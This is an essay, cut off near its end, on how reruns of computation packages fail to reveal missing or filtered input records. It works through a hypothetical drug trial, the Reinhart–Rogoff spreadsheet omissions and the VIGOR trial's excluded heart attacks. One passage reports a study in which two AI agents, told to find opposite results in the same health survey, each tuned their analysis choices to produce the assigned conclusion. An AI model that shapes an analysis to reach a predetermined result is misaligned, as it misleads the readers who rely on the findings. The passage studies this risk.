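# Verifying the Completeness and Lineage of Input Data in Computation Packages

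## What a successful rerun does and does not prove

A computation package is a bundle of data, code and instructions that lets another person rerun an analysis and obtain its reported results. Economists usually call it a replication package, and some other fields call it a research compendium. The practice dates from the early 1990s, when the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout wanted to pass his laboratory's computations on to colleagues, students and sponsors. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, point out that his list of beneficiaries began with the author and ended with the general public. Journals and readers now use these packages to check strangers' work, which is harder than what Claerbout had in mind because a stranger may have left something out.

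*Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual contents of a package: the code, any data the authors are allowed to redistribute, and a README that explains how to run the code and where all the data came from, including data left out of the package. The person doing the rerun installs the software, runs the code, and compares the resulting tables and figures with those in the article. If they match, the rerun has established that this code produces this result from this file.

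A successful rerun rules out a mistyped table or a manual step that somebody forgot to write down. Papers don't always pass this test. The SCORE project, a large reassessment of the social and behavioural sciences, tested 143 papers and reproduced 54% of them precisely and 74% at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

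The usual definition of reproducibility takes the input data as given and does not address how they were assembled. Under the definition in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019), a result is reproducible if someone who starts with the same input data and repeats the same analysis, with the same code and under the same conditions, gets a consistent answer.

People who run such checks are mostly open about their limits. *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes a scheme in which a volunteer runs an author's code and publishes a certificate of the output, generally after two to five hours of work. The volunteer checks only the "mechanics", meaning whether the code generates the output its author claims, not whether it is the right code for the problem. Two of the first 25 certificates cover runs on a demonstration subset or a subsample of the data, which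 is a good test of mechanics. The Dutch data repository 4TU.ResearchData now offers the check with a "Code Works" badge and warns authors on its *CODECHECK* page that the service does not assess scientific correctness or code quality.

Reruns sometimes succeed on faulty analyses. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, a study of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals, found that over 85% of results were fully reproducible. It also found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. If both figures count studies, at least one in ten reran cleanly despite containing a coding error. The later published version, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), reports that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant, with the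 same sign, in robustness checks.

In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues claimed to have found genomic signatures that predicted whether a patient would respond to chemotherapy. Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang could reproduce the published numbers only by deliberately putting errors into the analysis code. Peng and Hicks, who describe the case, call the analysis reproducible but profoundly incorrect.

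Some researchers prefer a broader definition of reproducibility. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) rejects the narrow definition because, under it, even a bug in the code does not make a result irreproducible. The objection is fair, but a broader definition would not make a rerun prove any more. Leek and Peng (2015), in *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, name three problems that a reproducible analysis may still have: confounding from omitted variables, poor study design and missing data. A careful reader of the package has some chance of spotting the first two, but the package may hold no sign that whole records are missing.

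### From source record to result

Data reach a result in stages. Take a drug trial. A nurse notes in a patient's file that the patient has recovered. That note is the source record, the first recorded form of the observation, held where somebody created it. The hospital exports a file from its records, and the file exactly as exported is the raw data. An analyst then renames columns, merges in other files, removes some patients and saves the analysis dataset, which is the file the statistical code reads. Finally the code turns the analysis dataset into the result, say a difference in recovery rates:

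source records → raw data → analysis dataset → result

The recorded version of this chain is the lineage of the data, or its provenance, and several standards exist for writing it down.

Some packages begin with the analysis dataset, so a rerun covers only the last step in the chain. Others include the raw data and the cleaning code, so a rerun covers the last two. A rerun normally can't cover the first step, because the source records stay in the hospital. Peng and Hicks give a reason for starting late. If a study collected data on influenza but the paper reports only the rate of hospitalisation for heart attacks, nobody needs the influenza data to reproduce the paper. They use "analytic dataset" for the data that links directly to a published number. Starting there is sensible, but it means a package can satisfy the definition even when records dropped out at a step before the package begins.

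The SCORE figures give some idea of how poorly researchers document the steps from source data to analysis dataset. Where authors shared both data and code, re-analysts reproduced 77% of papers precisely. Where re-analysts had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources, such as census data, the share fell to 11%. The gap is not a rate of misconduct, because re-analysts make mistakes when rebuilding a dataset, and authors who share everything may be more careful to begin with. Still, a reader who tries to rebuild the analysis dataset from its source usually finds the instructions missing.

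A successful rerun leaves four claims about the input open.

Authenticity is the claim that the raw data match what the source issued. If the hospital's export has "not recovered" but the file in the package has "recovered", the code will count a recovery.

Completeness is the claim that every record in the declared scope is either in the data or accounted for as excluded. The scope is the set of records that ought to be present, for instance all patients whom the hospital randomised between two dates. Without a declared scope, nobody can say whether 175 patients is all of them. Reviewers also use "complete" in a different sense, to mean that the package contains everything the code needs. Nüst and Eglen reason that if the code ran, the authors must have supplied all the code and data. This is right for files, since a program stops when it cannot open one. But a missing row does not stop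 a program, which can average 75 numbers as easily as 100.

The third claim is that the analyst applied the exclusion rules correctly. An exclusion rule states a condition for removing records before analysis, such as "patients who never took a first dose". Applying it correctly means removing every record that meets the condition and no others. A package can help verify this claim if it contains the raw data and the code that removes the records, because a reader can compare the code with the rule. If the package starts with the analysis dataset, the records have already been removed, and the reader can't check that step from the package.

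Fixity is the claim that the data have not changed since a stated moment. A rerun that matches the article suggests that the file is still the one the authors used, but it would not reveal a change to a column that the published tables don't use, or any change made before the authors computed the results.

### A trial with 25 patients missing

Suppose a hospital gives a new drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. Sixty patients recover in each group, so the trial detects no effect. Before building the package, the analyst deletes the records of 25 treated patients who did not recover.

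| | Treated arm | Placebo arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | none |
| After the deletion | 60 of 75 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 points |

The usual test for two proportions pools the arms, which gives a recovery rate of 120/175, or 0.686. The standard error of the difference is √(0.686 × 0.314 × (1/75 + 1/100)), about 0.071. Dividing the difference of 0.20 by 0.071 gives a z of about 2.8 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.005. By the conventional threshold of 0.05, this is strong evidence that the drug worked, although it did not. Deleting 19 records instead of 25 would still have brought p just under 0.05.

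Every rerun reproduces the 80%, the z-statistic and the p-value. The code is correct, the test is the standard one, and each of the 175 remaining rows is accurate.

A suspicious reader might notice that the arms are uneven, but this proves little, because if the hospital had assigned patients by coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 75 to 100 would occur about 7% of the time. An analyst worried about the imbalance could also delete 25 recovered patients from the placebo arm, which would leave 75 patients in each arm and recovery rates of 80% against 47%.

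### Why the package cannot settle completeness

No test of a package alone can rule out that patients were deleted. Suppose a second hospital really did enrol only 175 patients, 75 on the drug and 100 on placebo, and 60 recovered in each group. Its analyst packages all of their records. The first hospital's analyst deletes 25 patients and renumbers the rest. The two packages can now be identical, byte for byte, with the same data file, code and README.

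A test confined to the package takes the package as its only input. The honest package and the filtered one are identical, so the test must pass both or reject both, and either way it is wrong about one of them. This is true of a statistical screen and of a human expert with unlimited time. Telling the two hospitals apart therefore requires some evidence from outside the package, such as the randomisation list or the pharmacy's count of the patients to whom it dispensed drugs. A figure obtained independently of a file and compared with it is called a control total.

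Investigators sometimes catch filtered data from the package alone, for example when patient numbers have gaps or a README mentions 200 patients but the file contains 175. These checks take so little effort that everyone should do them. However, finding no contradiction doesn't prove that the data is complete, because someone may have removed the inconsistencies. Even a gap in the numbering is evidence of missing records only if one knows from an outside source that the hospital issued numbers in sequence.

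Another reply is to add the outside evidence, the randomisation list, to the package. This helps if the list comes from someone other than the analyst, or if someone fixed its contents before the analyst knew who had recovered. Otherwise, the same 25 names can be missing from the list too.

Auditors have long worked with the same limit. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, states that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and must instead select from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, to find sales that a company made but did not book, an auditor starts from the shipping documents and looks for each shipment in the ledger. Starting from the ledger would confirm the recorded sales but miss the others, and a rerun has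 the same limit because it uses only the input data recorded in the package.

The outside record can also be incomplete. If the hospital never recorded a patient, checking the data against the randomisation list will not reveal the omission. Readers can therefore judge completeness only against a record they have decided to trust.

### What a hash protects

Many packages come with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single digit anywhere in the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share a string. If the authors publish a file's hash today, anyone who receives a copy in ten years can compute the hash again and see whether the copy is exact. This is a good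 test of fixity, but it is easy to assume that it proves more.

A hash protects only the file it was computed from. If the analyst in the example hashes the 175-row file after the deletion, the hash will continue to match that file, but the 25 patients will still be missing. A fabricated file also has a valid hash. To help detect the deletion, someone has to compute the hash from the 200-row export before the analyst touches it, and store the hash where the analyst cannot replace it. The later file would then fail to match, and the analyst would have to explain why. An outsider could not tell from the mismatch alone which rows had been deleted, or whether any had, since renaming a column also changes the hash. Hash manifests and Merkle trees extend the method to many files or single records, but the same condition about timing applies.

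### Exclusion, loss, selection and fabrication

Suppose someone checks a source outside the package and learns that the hospital randomised 200 patients, while the file has 175. They do not yet know why the file has 25 fewer.

The removal may be a legitimate exclusion. Perhaps the investigators wrote the protocol before they saw any outcomes, and it excluded patients who never took a first dose, as 25 people did not. A row ledger is a table that shows how many records enter, leave and drop out at each processing step, and why. If the package includes one, the 25 are accounted for and the data are complete in the sense above. Readers can then see the rule and argue about whether it was wise. It may not have been, because people who never start a treatment can differ from those who do, and dropping them from one arm may bias the comparison.

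Data can be lost by accident. For example, an analyst merges two files on the patient number, but one clinic has entered its numbers in a different format, so the merge drops that clinic's patients without warning. Such a loss can bias a result as badly as deliberate deletion when the lost patients have something in common, as these do in coming from the same clinic.

Undisclosed selection means that someone removed records, or devised a rule for removing them after seeing the results, and did not report it. Many such cases involve dishonesty, but the definition does not require it. An analyst may sincerely believe that the 25 patients had the wrong diagnosis, but readers who are never told about those patients cannot evaluate that belief. Undisclosed selection looks the same as an accident in the file alone, so distinguishing them requires evidence about the process, such as a dated protocol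 or an edit log.

Fabrication means inventing or altering records, so the data are not authentic, though they may look complete. If the analyst keeps all 200 patients but changes 20 of the treated ones from "not recovered" to "recovered", the treated arm now shows 80 recoveries in 100, the p-value is about 0.002, and the patient count still matches the randomisation list. Only comparing the values with the source records, for every patient or a sample, would find the change.

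### Readers who could not redo the analysis

These limits matter more because few readers can go back to the hospital's records. Privacy law may close them, and most people who act on an analysis have neither the time nor the training to repeat it. They see a result and perhaps a badge, which certifies only the final step, from the packaged data to the result.

Asking for raw data moves the check at least one step upstream, and it can change what happens to a paper. Nüst and Eglen recount how the editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa requested the raw data for 41 manuscripts before sending them to review. Authors withdrew 21, and 19 of the other 20 were rejected. Authors may withdraw for innocent reasons, such as lost files or the option of a less demanding journal, so these numbers do not measure fraud. They do suggest that the request tests something that rerunning a finished package would not.

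Software agents have made the reader's position harder by making analyses easy to produce. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents the same US health survey from 2017–2018. They instructed one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents had to make defensible choices, but they could vary the weighting, the covariates, how the outcome was constructed and who was included in the sample. Each agent produced the result it was told to find. The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported essentially no change (p = 0.855).

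It is a toy experiment with one dataset, and the two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the sample restrictions from that of the other choices. Still, someone who received only one of the two analyses could rerun it successfully and learn nothing about the other. Fa and Culjak suggest that publishers require a runnable package and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to break the main claim. That should expose fragile modelling choices. To detect records that never entered the package, however, the agent would need a count from someone other than the analyst, as a human reviewer would.

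## Growth and debt: country-years missing from a spreadsheet

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff asked in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) whether countries with large public debts grow more slowly. Each of their records, called a country-year, gave one country's public debt as a share of GDP and its growth rate for one year. They sorted the country-years of 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups by debt. Growth averaged 4.1% a year where debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% in both middle groups, and −0.1% where debt was above 90%.

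Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan for the US House of Representatives cited the six-page paper as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% of GDP harms growth.

Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried to reproduce the averages in a working paper, *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted debt and growth data for each country, with full notes on sources, but had not listed the series and years they used in the paper. Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce the published results from the posted files. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. Using it, they came close to the published figures and found that it left available records out of the average. They calculated average growth of 2.2% when debt was above 90% of GDP.

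### Two gaps and a choice of weights

One gap came from a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet, although the countries ran to row 49. It left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% in this period, so omitting them did not affect the top group, but Belgium was above 90% in 25 years.

The average also left out 1946–50 for Australia and Canada and 1946–49 for New Zealand, although the data were in the spreadsheet. All 14 of these country-years belonged in the highest-debt group.

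With every available record, the top group has 110 country-years. Without the early years it has 96, which is the number Reinhart and Rogoff printed. The formula then removed Belgium's 25 and left 71. (A table in the working paper prints 75 instead. That is what the formula error would leave by itself, with New Zealand's early years still in.)

Herndon and colleagues also disputed the weights, and gave every country-year in the group the same weight. Reinhart and Rogoff had first averaged each country's years in the group, then averaged the countries, so 19 years of British data counted as much as a single year from New Zealand.

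In the version for the Cambridge Journal of Economics, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), they calculated the effect of each fault alone and in combination. Their results for average growth above 90% debt fit in a small table:

| Data in the average | Each country-year counts equally | Each country counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All available | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% | 1.4% |
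| Early years missing only | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Both gaps | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The last step from 0.0% to the published −0.1% was a copying error. New Zealand's average was −7.6% on its own sheet but −7.9% on the summary sheet.

The formula error, the missing years and the weights each lower the average by 0.3 points on their own. If these effects added up, the average would have been 1.3%. Most of the further drop below 1.3% comes from New Zealand.

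### New Zealand's single year

New Zealand had five years with debt above 90%. Growth was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% in 1946–49, and −7.6% in 1951. Average growth over the five years was 2.58%. If only 1951 is included, the average is −7.6%.

After the formula error, seven countries were left in the top group. The other six had average growth of 2.9% (Greece), 2.4% (Ireland), 1.0% (Italy), 0.7% (Japan), 2.4% (United Kingdom) and −2.0% (United States), which add up to 7.4. The mean of the seven is therefore:

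- with all five New Zealand years, (7.4 + 2.58) / 7 = 1.43%
- with 1951 alone, (7.4 − 7.6) / 7 = −0.03%
- with 1951 alone and the copying slip, (7.4 − 7.9) / 7 = −0.07%, which rounds to the published −0.1%

Four missing records lowered average growth by almost 1.5 percentage points. If Reinhart and Rogoff had weighted all 110 country-years equally, losing the same four would have lowered it by about 0.1 points. So the number of missing records is a poor guide to how much the result changes, which depends on how much weight the method gives the remaining records.

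### Weighting is not a completeness fault

The choice of weights doesn't remove any records, so anyone with the complete data can try both methods and argue about which is better. Changing the weights can't restore records that are missing from the file.

There are reasons for either method. Reinhart and Rogoff did not want Greece, with its 19 high-debt years, to dominate the average. Their technical appendix for the New York Times, *Reinhart and Rogoff* (2013), quotes the econometrician James Hamilton, who thought it "quite unjustified" to see a deep flaw in their weights. Herndon and colleagues accept that a country's successive years resemble each other, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one. But they object that a single year should not count as much as 19, and that the original paper never defended the choice. This is an ordinary disagreement about modelling,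 which no check on the input data could settle.

How much of the error each issue caused depends on which is corrected first. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, attributes most of the difference to the weights. This is defensible if the weights are corrected first, since pooling the country-years raises the average from 0.0% to 1.7% and restoring the missing records then adds only 0.5 points. But if the records are restored first, the average rises from 0.0% to 1.9%, and pooling then adds only 0.3 points.

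Both orders are arithmetically valid. For judging completeness, though, it makes more sense to keep the authors' method and restore the data, because this shows what they would have found with all their records. They would have found an average of 1.9%, so on this test the missing records account for nearly the whole error. Rogoff's claim that the formula error was minor is better supported, since correcting only that error would have raised the average to 0.3%.

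### Why a rerun gives the same wrong number

The working spreadsheet was a small computation package, with data and formulas in one file. Anyone who recalculated it would have got −0.1% again, because the formula would still have stopped at row 44 and New Zealand's average would still have rested on 1951. Herndon and colleagues in effect reran the analysis and got the same figure.

Their earlier failure to reproduce −0.1% from the posted country files was more informative. Their first results from those files were already close to the ones they later presented as correct. The files contained data from before the spreadsheet's averaging step, so its choice of rows did not affect them.

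In a footnote they recommend reproducible code over working spreadsheets. Code makes it easier to see which rows enter a calculation, but that helps only if someone reads the script.

The printed paper also contained two clues to the missing data. The notes to the main figure listed all 20 countries and gave 96 observations with debt above 90% of GDP, and the text named Belgium among the recent high-debt cases. The average used only 71 observations, none of them from Belgium. Readers could have used the printed 96 as a control total, but only if they knew how many rows the formula had read.

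The other clue is in the paper's table of average growth by country over a much longer period, 1790–2009, which gives an overall average at the foot of each column. In the column for debt above 90%, 14 countries have an entry, and their mean is 2.0%. The printed average is 1.7%, which is the mean without Australia, Belgium and Canada. A reader could have noticed the formula error in 2010 by averaging that column with a calculator.

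The day after they received the critique, Reinhart and Rogoff wrote in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* that this table did not have the same issues. In their *Errata* (2013), dated 5 May, they accepted that the formula error affected the long period as well. Correcting it and a few other cells raised the 1.7% to 1.9%.

Adding up the column would not have exposed the missing early years, because their absence affected only the averages for 1946–2009. Finding them requires comparing the records in the calculation with those in the source.

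### The coverage grid

A coverage grid makes this comparison one record at a time, with a row for every country in the declared scope and a column for every year. The grid for Reinhart and Rogoff's post-war sample has 20 rows and 64 columns, or 1,280 cells. Each cell records whether the source holds usable data for that country and year, and whether the calculation used them.

A cell that is "held and used" needs no attention. A cell with no data in the source is an ordinary gap, such as the missing debt figures for France in the mid-1970s. Each cell that is "held but not used" needs a stated exclusion rule or a correction.

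The grid below covers 1946–1951, using the high-debt years that Herndon and colleagues list. A dash means that debt was not above 90% or that the source had no data.

| | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | not used | not used | not used | not used | not used | – |
| Belgium | – | not used | – | – | – | – |
| Canada | not used | not used | not used | not used | not used | – |
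| New Zealand | not used | not used | not used | not used | – | used |
| United Kingdom | used | used | used | used | used | used |
| United States | used | used | used | used | – | – |

Fifteen cells are marked "not used". The other 24 omissions are all for Belgium, in 1984–2005 and 2008–09. Together, these 39 omissions account for the difference between 110 and 71.

The pattern of gaps also helps diagnose the cause. Belgium is missing from the calculation in every year, which points to a fault affecting whole countries, such as a short formula range or a failed merge. New Zealand is missing for a block of years and then appears, which suggests a start date that somebody chose or mistyped. Australia and Canada had both problems. Correcting the formula range would not have restored their early years, and checking the grid again would have shown those years still missing.

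Comparing only the total number of observations would have hidden the missing data. Reinhart and Rogoff's notes list 1,180 observations across all four debt groups, while the counts in the reanalysis by Herndon and colleagues add up to 1,175. The original paper had 14 fewer observations than the reanalysis in the highest-debt group, but its total was still higher, mainly because it had 17 more in the lowest-debt group.

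A short script can build such a grid once the data are in order. Finding out which records the calculation used is harder. That list has to come from the calculation itself, for example from code that writes out every row entering an average. An author's description isn't enough, as the printed 96 shows. Outsiders did not get the spreadsheet until 2013. According to Rogoff, the journal did not require data for proceedings papers in 2010, and only a handful of the several dozen in that volume included them.

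Herndon and colleagues were also fortunate that the spreadsheet still contained the unused records. If someone had deleted New Zealand's early years before sharing the file, the grid would have shown four harmless-looking gaps, and the deletion could have been discovered only from the posted country files or New Zealand's own statistics.

A grid also does not test whether a value is right, which is a question of authenticity. The −7.6% for New Zealand in 1951 came from a widely used dataset by the economic historian Angus Maddison. New Zealand's historical statistics instead show a boom of 13.9–15.6% that year and a bust in 1952. Reinhart and Rogoff could not establish from the available information which dating was correct, though Rogoff later blamed a probable transcription error in the Maddison data. The grid would mark 1951 as "used" with either figure.

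### What the authors conceded

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula error immediately but rejected the charge of selective omission "in the strongest terms". They said they were still filling gaps in a new dataset, and had only just added New Zealand's figures for the years around the war and not yet checked whether these were comparable with later ones.

In their erratum, correcting the formula raised average growth when debt exceeded 90% of GDP from −0.1% to 0.3%. Adding New Zealand's 1948 and 1949 then raised it to 1.0% with the Maddison series, or 2.0% with the series from New Zealand's historical statistics. Australia's and Canada's early years still seem to be missing, because the seven countries above plus Belgium average 0.3%, and including Australia and Canada would have raised that to about 0.9%.

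Reinhart and Rogoff also maintain that their central message still holds. In the corrected averages, growth is 2.2% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP, against 3.2% in the group below it. They say they had always stressed the median, and the published median above 90% was 1.6%, much less extreme than the published average. Herndon and colleagues deny that growth falls sharply at 90%, but not that it is somewhat lower at high debt.

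### What the record can decide about intent

The formula error was almost certainly an accident. It removed the first five countries in alphabetical order, and nobody trying to engineer a result would choose countries that way. Herndon and colleagues also call it unintentional.

Reinhart and Rogoff's critics call the omission of the early years deliberate, but the evidence is mixed. Reinhart and Rogoff kept the United States for 1946–49, when its growth averaged −2.0%, but left out three countries whose growth over the omitted years was positive on average. They must have known about the omitted figures, because their long-period table used New Zealand's. They also remarked in the text that growth in Australia and New Zealand had not deteriorated at very high debt, and that such cases clustered after the war.

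That remark also counts in their favour, since people hiding inconvenient records don't usually mention them in the same paper. They also left out Spain for 1959–80, when it had low debt and averaged about 6% growth, because their sources disagreed. Including it would have strengthened their result by widening the gap between low-debt and high-debt countries. And they gave their critics the file that exposed the problem.

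Their explanations are not fully consistent. In April 2013 they described the New Zealand figures as not yet vetted, and in October Rogoff wrote that they had excluded observations with unresolved uncertainties. But the May erratum called the addition of 1948 and 1949 a coding correction, because the summary table in their spreadsheet listed those years as included. Perhaps they left out 1946–47 on purpose and 1948–49 by mistake. The spreadsheet shows which cells the average used, but not who left the others out, when, or why.

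I would not infer dishonesty from this.

 

Whatever the motive, readers of the 2010 paper had no way to know that the post-war average left these years out. If Reinhart and Rogoff excluded the years because they doubted the figures, they were applying an exclusion rule, and one sentence in the notes would have let readers judge it. To show that they had these doubts before they saw the result, they would need something like a dated note written before anyone calculated the average. They cite no such note in the erratum, and Rogoff cites none in the FAQ.

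## The VIGOR drug trial: heart attacks after the cut-off date

Reinhart and Rogoff could not point to a dated rule for leaving out New Zealand's early years. When critics asked why a published trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had left out three heart attacks, its maker, Merck, said it did have such a rule.

The VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller that can cause ulcers and bleeding. It ran from January 1999 to March 2000 at 301 clinics. Merck randomly assigned 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib and 4,029 to naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier, Laine, Reicin and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2000) reported that patients on rofecoxib had fewer than half as many ulcers, bleeds and perforations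 as those on naproxen.

Heart attacks, however, were more common on rofecoxib than on naproxen. The article gave only percentages, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, which correspond to 17 and 4 heart attacks. In February 2001 a committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss the trial. Merck's briefing for that meeting, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), has a table showing 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.

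The three extra heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib, came after 10 February 2000, the last day on which the article counted cardiovascular events. Merck kept counting stomach events for about another month.

### What three heart attacks change

Follow-up in the two arms was almost identical, at 2,698 and 2,699 person-years (a person-year is one patient followed for one year). The ratio of heart attack rates is therefore just the ratio of the counts. It rises from 17/4 = 4.25 to 20/4 = 5.00, an increase of 18%. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, worked out the ratios with and without the three events:

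| Patients and period | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, to 10 February | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All, whole trial | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| Aspirin not indicated, to 10 February | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| Aspirin not indicated, whole trial | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

Including the three heart attacks would have changed little in the printed article. The article inverted the ratio, giving naproxen's risk relative to rofecoxib's, which is 4/17 = 0.24 without the three heart attacks and 4/20 = 0.20 with them. Both round to 0.2 at the one decimal place the article used. The percentage for rofecoxib would have changed from 0.4% to 0.5%. From February 2001, any reader could have divided Merck's 20 heart attacks by the 4,047 rofecoxib patients and noticed the discrepancy, but it was a difference of only one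 digit.

The lower half of the table bears on the article's suggestion that the danger lay mainly with patients who should have been taking aspirin. About 4% of the patients had a medical history that called for low-dose aspirin, which the trial did not allow. Eight of them had heart attacks on rofecoxib and none on naproxen. All three late heart attacks were in the other 96%. Curfman and colleagues say that leaving out these heart attacks produced a misleading conclusion about the two groups.

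The conclusion was weak even on the published counts. If rofecoxib had the same effect in both groups, all four naproxen heart attacks would still fall in the larger group about 12% of the time, or 17% with the three events restored. Neither figure is much evidence that the effect differed between the groups.

Merck also argued that the gap arose because naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, and not because rofecoxib harms it. Merck conceded in its briefing that the VIGOR results alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Like the dispute over weighting country-years, this is a dispute about interpretation that complete data would not have settled. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a later trial found more heart attacks and strokes on the drug than on placebo.

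### How the omission came to light

The extra heart attacks became public in February 2001. The journal's editors learned of them that year and assumed they had come too late for the authors to include. The editors changed their minds in November 2005, when lawyers suing Merck obtained an internal memorandum and the journal received a copy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2000 | Last day for counting cardiovascular events |
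| 17 March 2000 | The trial ends |
| 18 May 2000 | The authors submit the manuscript |
| 5 July 2000 | The memorandum records the three further heart attacks |
| 23 November 2000 | The journal publishes the article |
| 8 February 2001 | The FDA committee meets, with 20 and 4 in its papers |
| December 2005 | The journal publishes its expression of concern |
| 22 February 2006 | The journal reaffirms it and prints the authors' replies |

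An expression of concern warns readers about an article without retracting it. In this one, Curfman and colleagues reported that at least two of the VIGOR authors knew about the three heart attacks at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions. Curfman and colleagues also found, from a computer diskette, that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was submitted. They asked the authors for a correction.

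The editors can also be criticized, because they had known the higher count for more than four years. In *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, Berman (2021) faults the trial, the journal and the FDA's committee.

Eleven authors who did not work for Merck replied together, and the two who did replied separately. *Dispute over Vioxx study plays out in New England journal* (Kondro, 2006) reports that Bombardier maintained Merck had fixed the cardiovascular cut-off before the events occurred. The editors answered that someone should have told them about the two different dates. In its first statement, carried by the trade magazine MM&M, Merck also said that it had disclosed the three events to the FDA in 2000 and that they did not materially change the conclusions. Merck (2006) defended both the analysis and the disclosure again on the day the journal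 reaffirmed its concern.

### Was the cut-off fair?

Every trial needs a closing date, because reports keep arriving after the last visit and a committee has to review each one before anyone can analyse it. If authors add late events whenever they hear of them, they can choose which events to find out about. Keeping to a planned date protects against this.

There is also no sign in the numbers that anyone picked the date to remove an unusual cluster. Up to 10 February there were 17 heart attacks in 2,315 person-years on rofecoxib, and the editors estimated that another 383 person-years followed. The earlier rate would give about 2.8 heart attacks in that time (17 × 383/2,315), and there were three. The estimate of 383 looks high, because it would require nearly all the patients to have still been in the trial, and more than 1,100 of those on rofecoxib stopped early. A lower figure brings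 the expected number closer to two. Either way, almost any cut-off a month before the end would have removed a few heart attacks, most of them on rofecoxib.

That last point also counts against Merck. A trial that counts harms for a shorter time than benefits understates the harms, no matter who chose the dates or when. Over the whole trial, 65 fewer patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed stomach event (56 against 121). Up to the cut-off there were 13 extra heart attacks on the drug, or one for every five stomach events avoided. Over the whole trial there were 16, or one for about every four. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needed stomach events and heart attacks counted over the same period.

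Workload does not obviously explain the difference in cut-off dates, since the stomach events had the later date even though there were more of them to review. Li, the FDA's statistician, records in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* that reviewers had to assess possible stomach events in 208 patients but only 98 cardiovascular cases.

The authors' weakest point is that they did not mention the cut-off rule. They could have kept to the planned analysis and added a sentence reporting the later events, which two of them knew about before either revision. The article neither counted the three heart attacks nor listed them as excluded, so it was incomplete even if Merck set the date in good faith.

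### Dating a cut-off

The three heart attacks all happened after 10 February 2000, so a document that names the cut-off and can be shown to have existed by that day would prove that nobody chose the cut-off with them in mind. A signed analysis plan would be enough if someone other than Merck, such as the FDA or an ethics committee, held a copy. A company's own file is weaker evidence because the company controls its dates, and statements made in 2005, after the dispute began, are weaker still.

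But a person choosing the date might also have known about the earlier heart attacks, which made up most of the total. Someone who had seen them by treatment arm could have predicted that a shorter count would help rofecoxib. The relevant question is therefore whether the choice came before anyone involved had seen cardiovascular results for the two arms.

Accounts differ on who chose the date. Bombardier says Merck did. Another VIGOR author, Thomas Schnitzer, says in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that the trial's safety monitoring board did. Only such a board sees results by treatment arm while a trial is running, so that it can stop the trial if one treatment proves dangerous. If Schnitzer is right, the people who set the date may already have seen that there were more heart attacks on rofecoxib, but they would also have had less reason than Merck to favour the drug.

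To settle this, an investigator would need the board's minutes, the tables it received, the dated drafts of the analysis plan, and a record of who at Merck had access to results by treatment arm. An innocent explanation is quite possible, but the words "specified in advance" do not establish one unless someone states which event the specification preceded.

Schnitzer adds that the investigators outside Merck did not learn of the extra events until six months after publication. If so, most of the article's authors could not have noticed that anything was missing.

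### Checking an exclusion rule against the original records

The same procedure works for a cut-off date, an eligibility criterion or any other exclusion rule. It requires records for individual patients, which Merck and the FDA had but readers did not.

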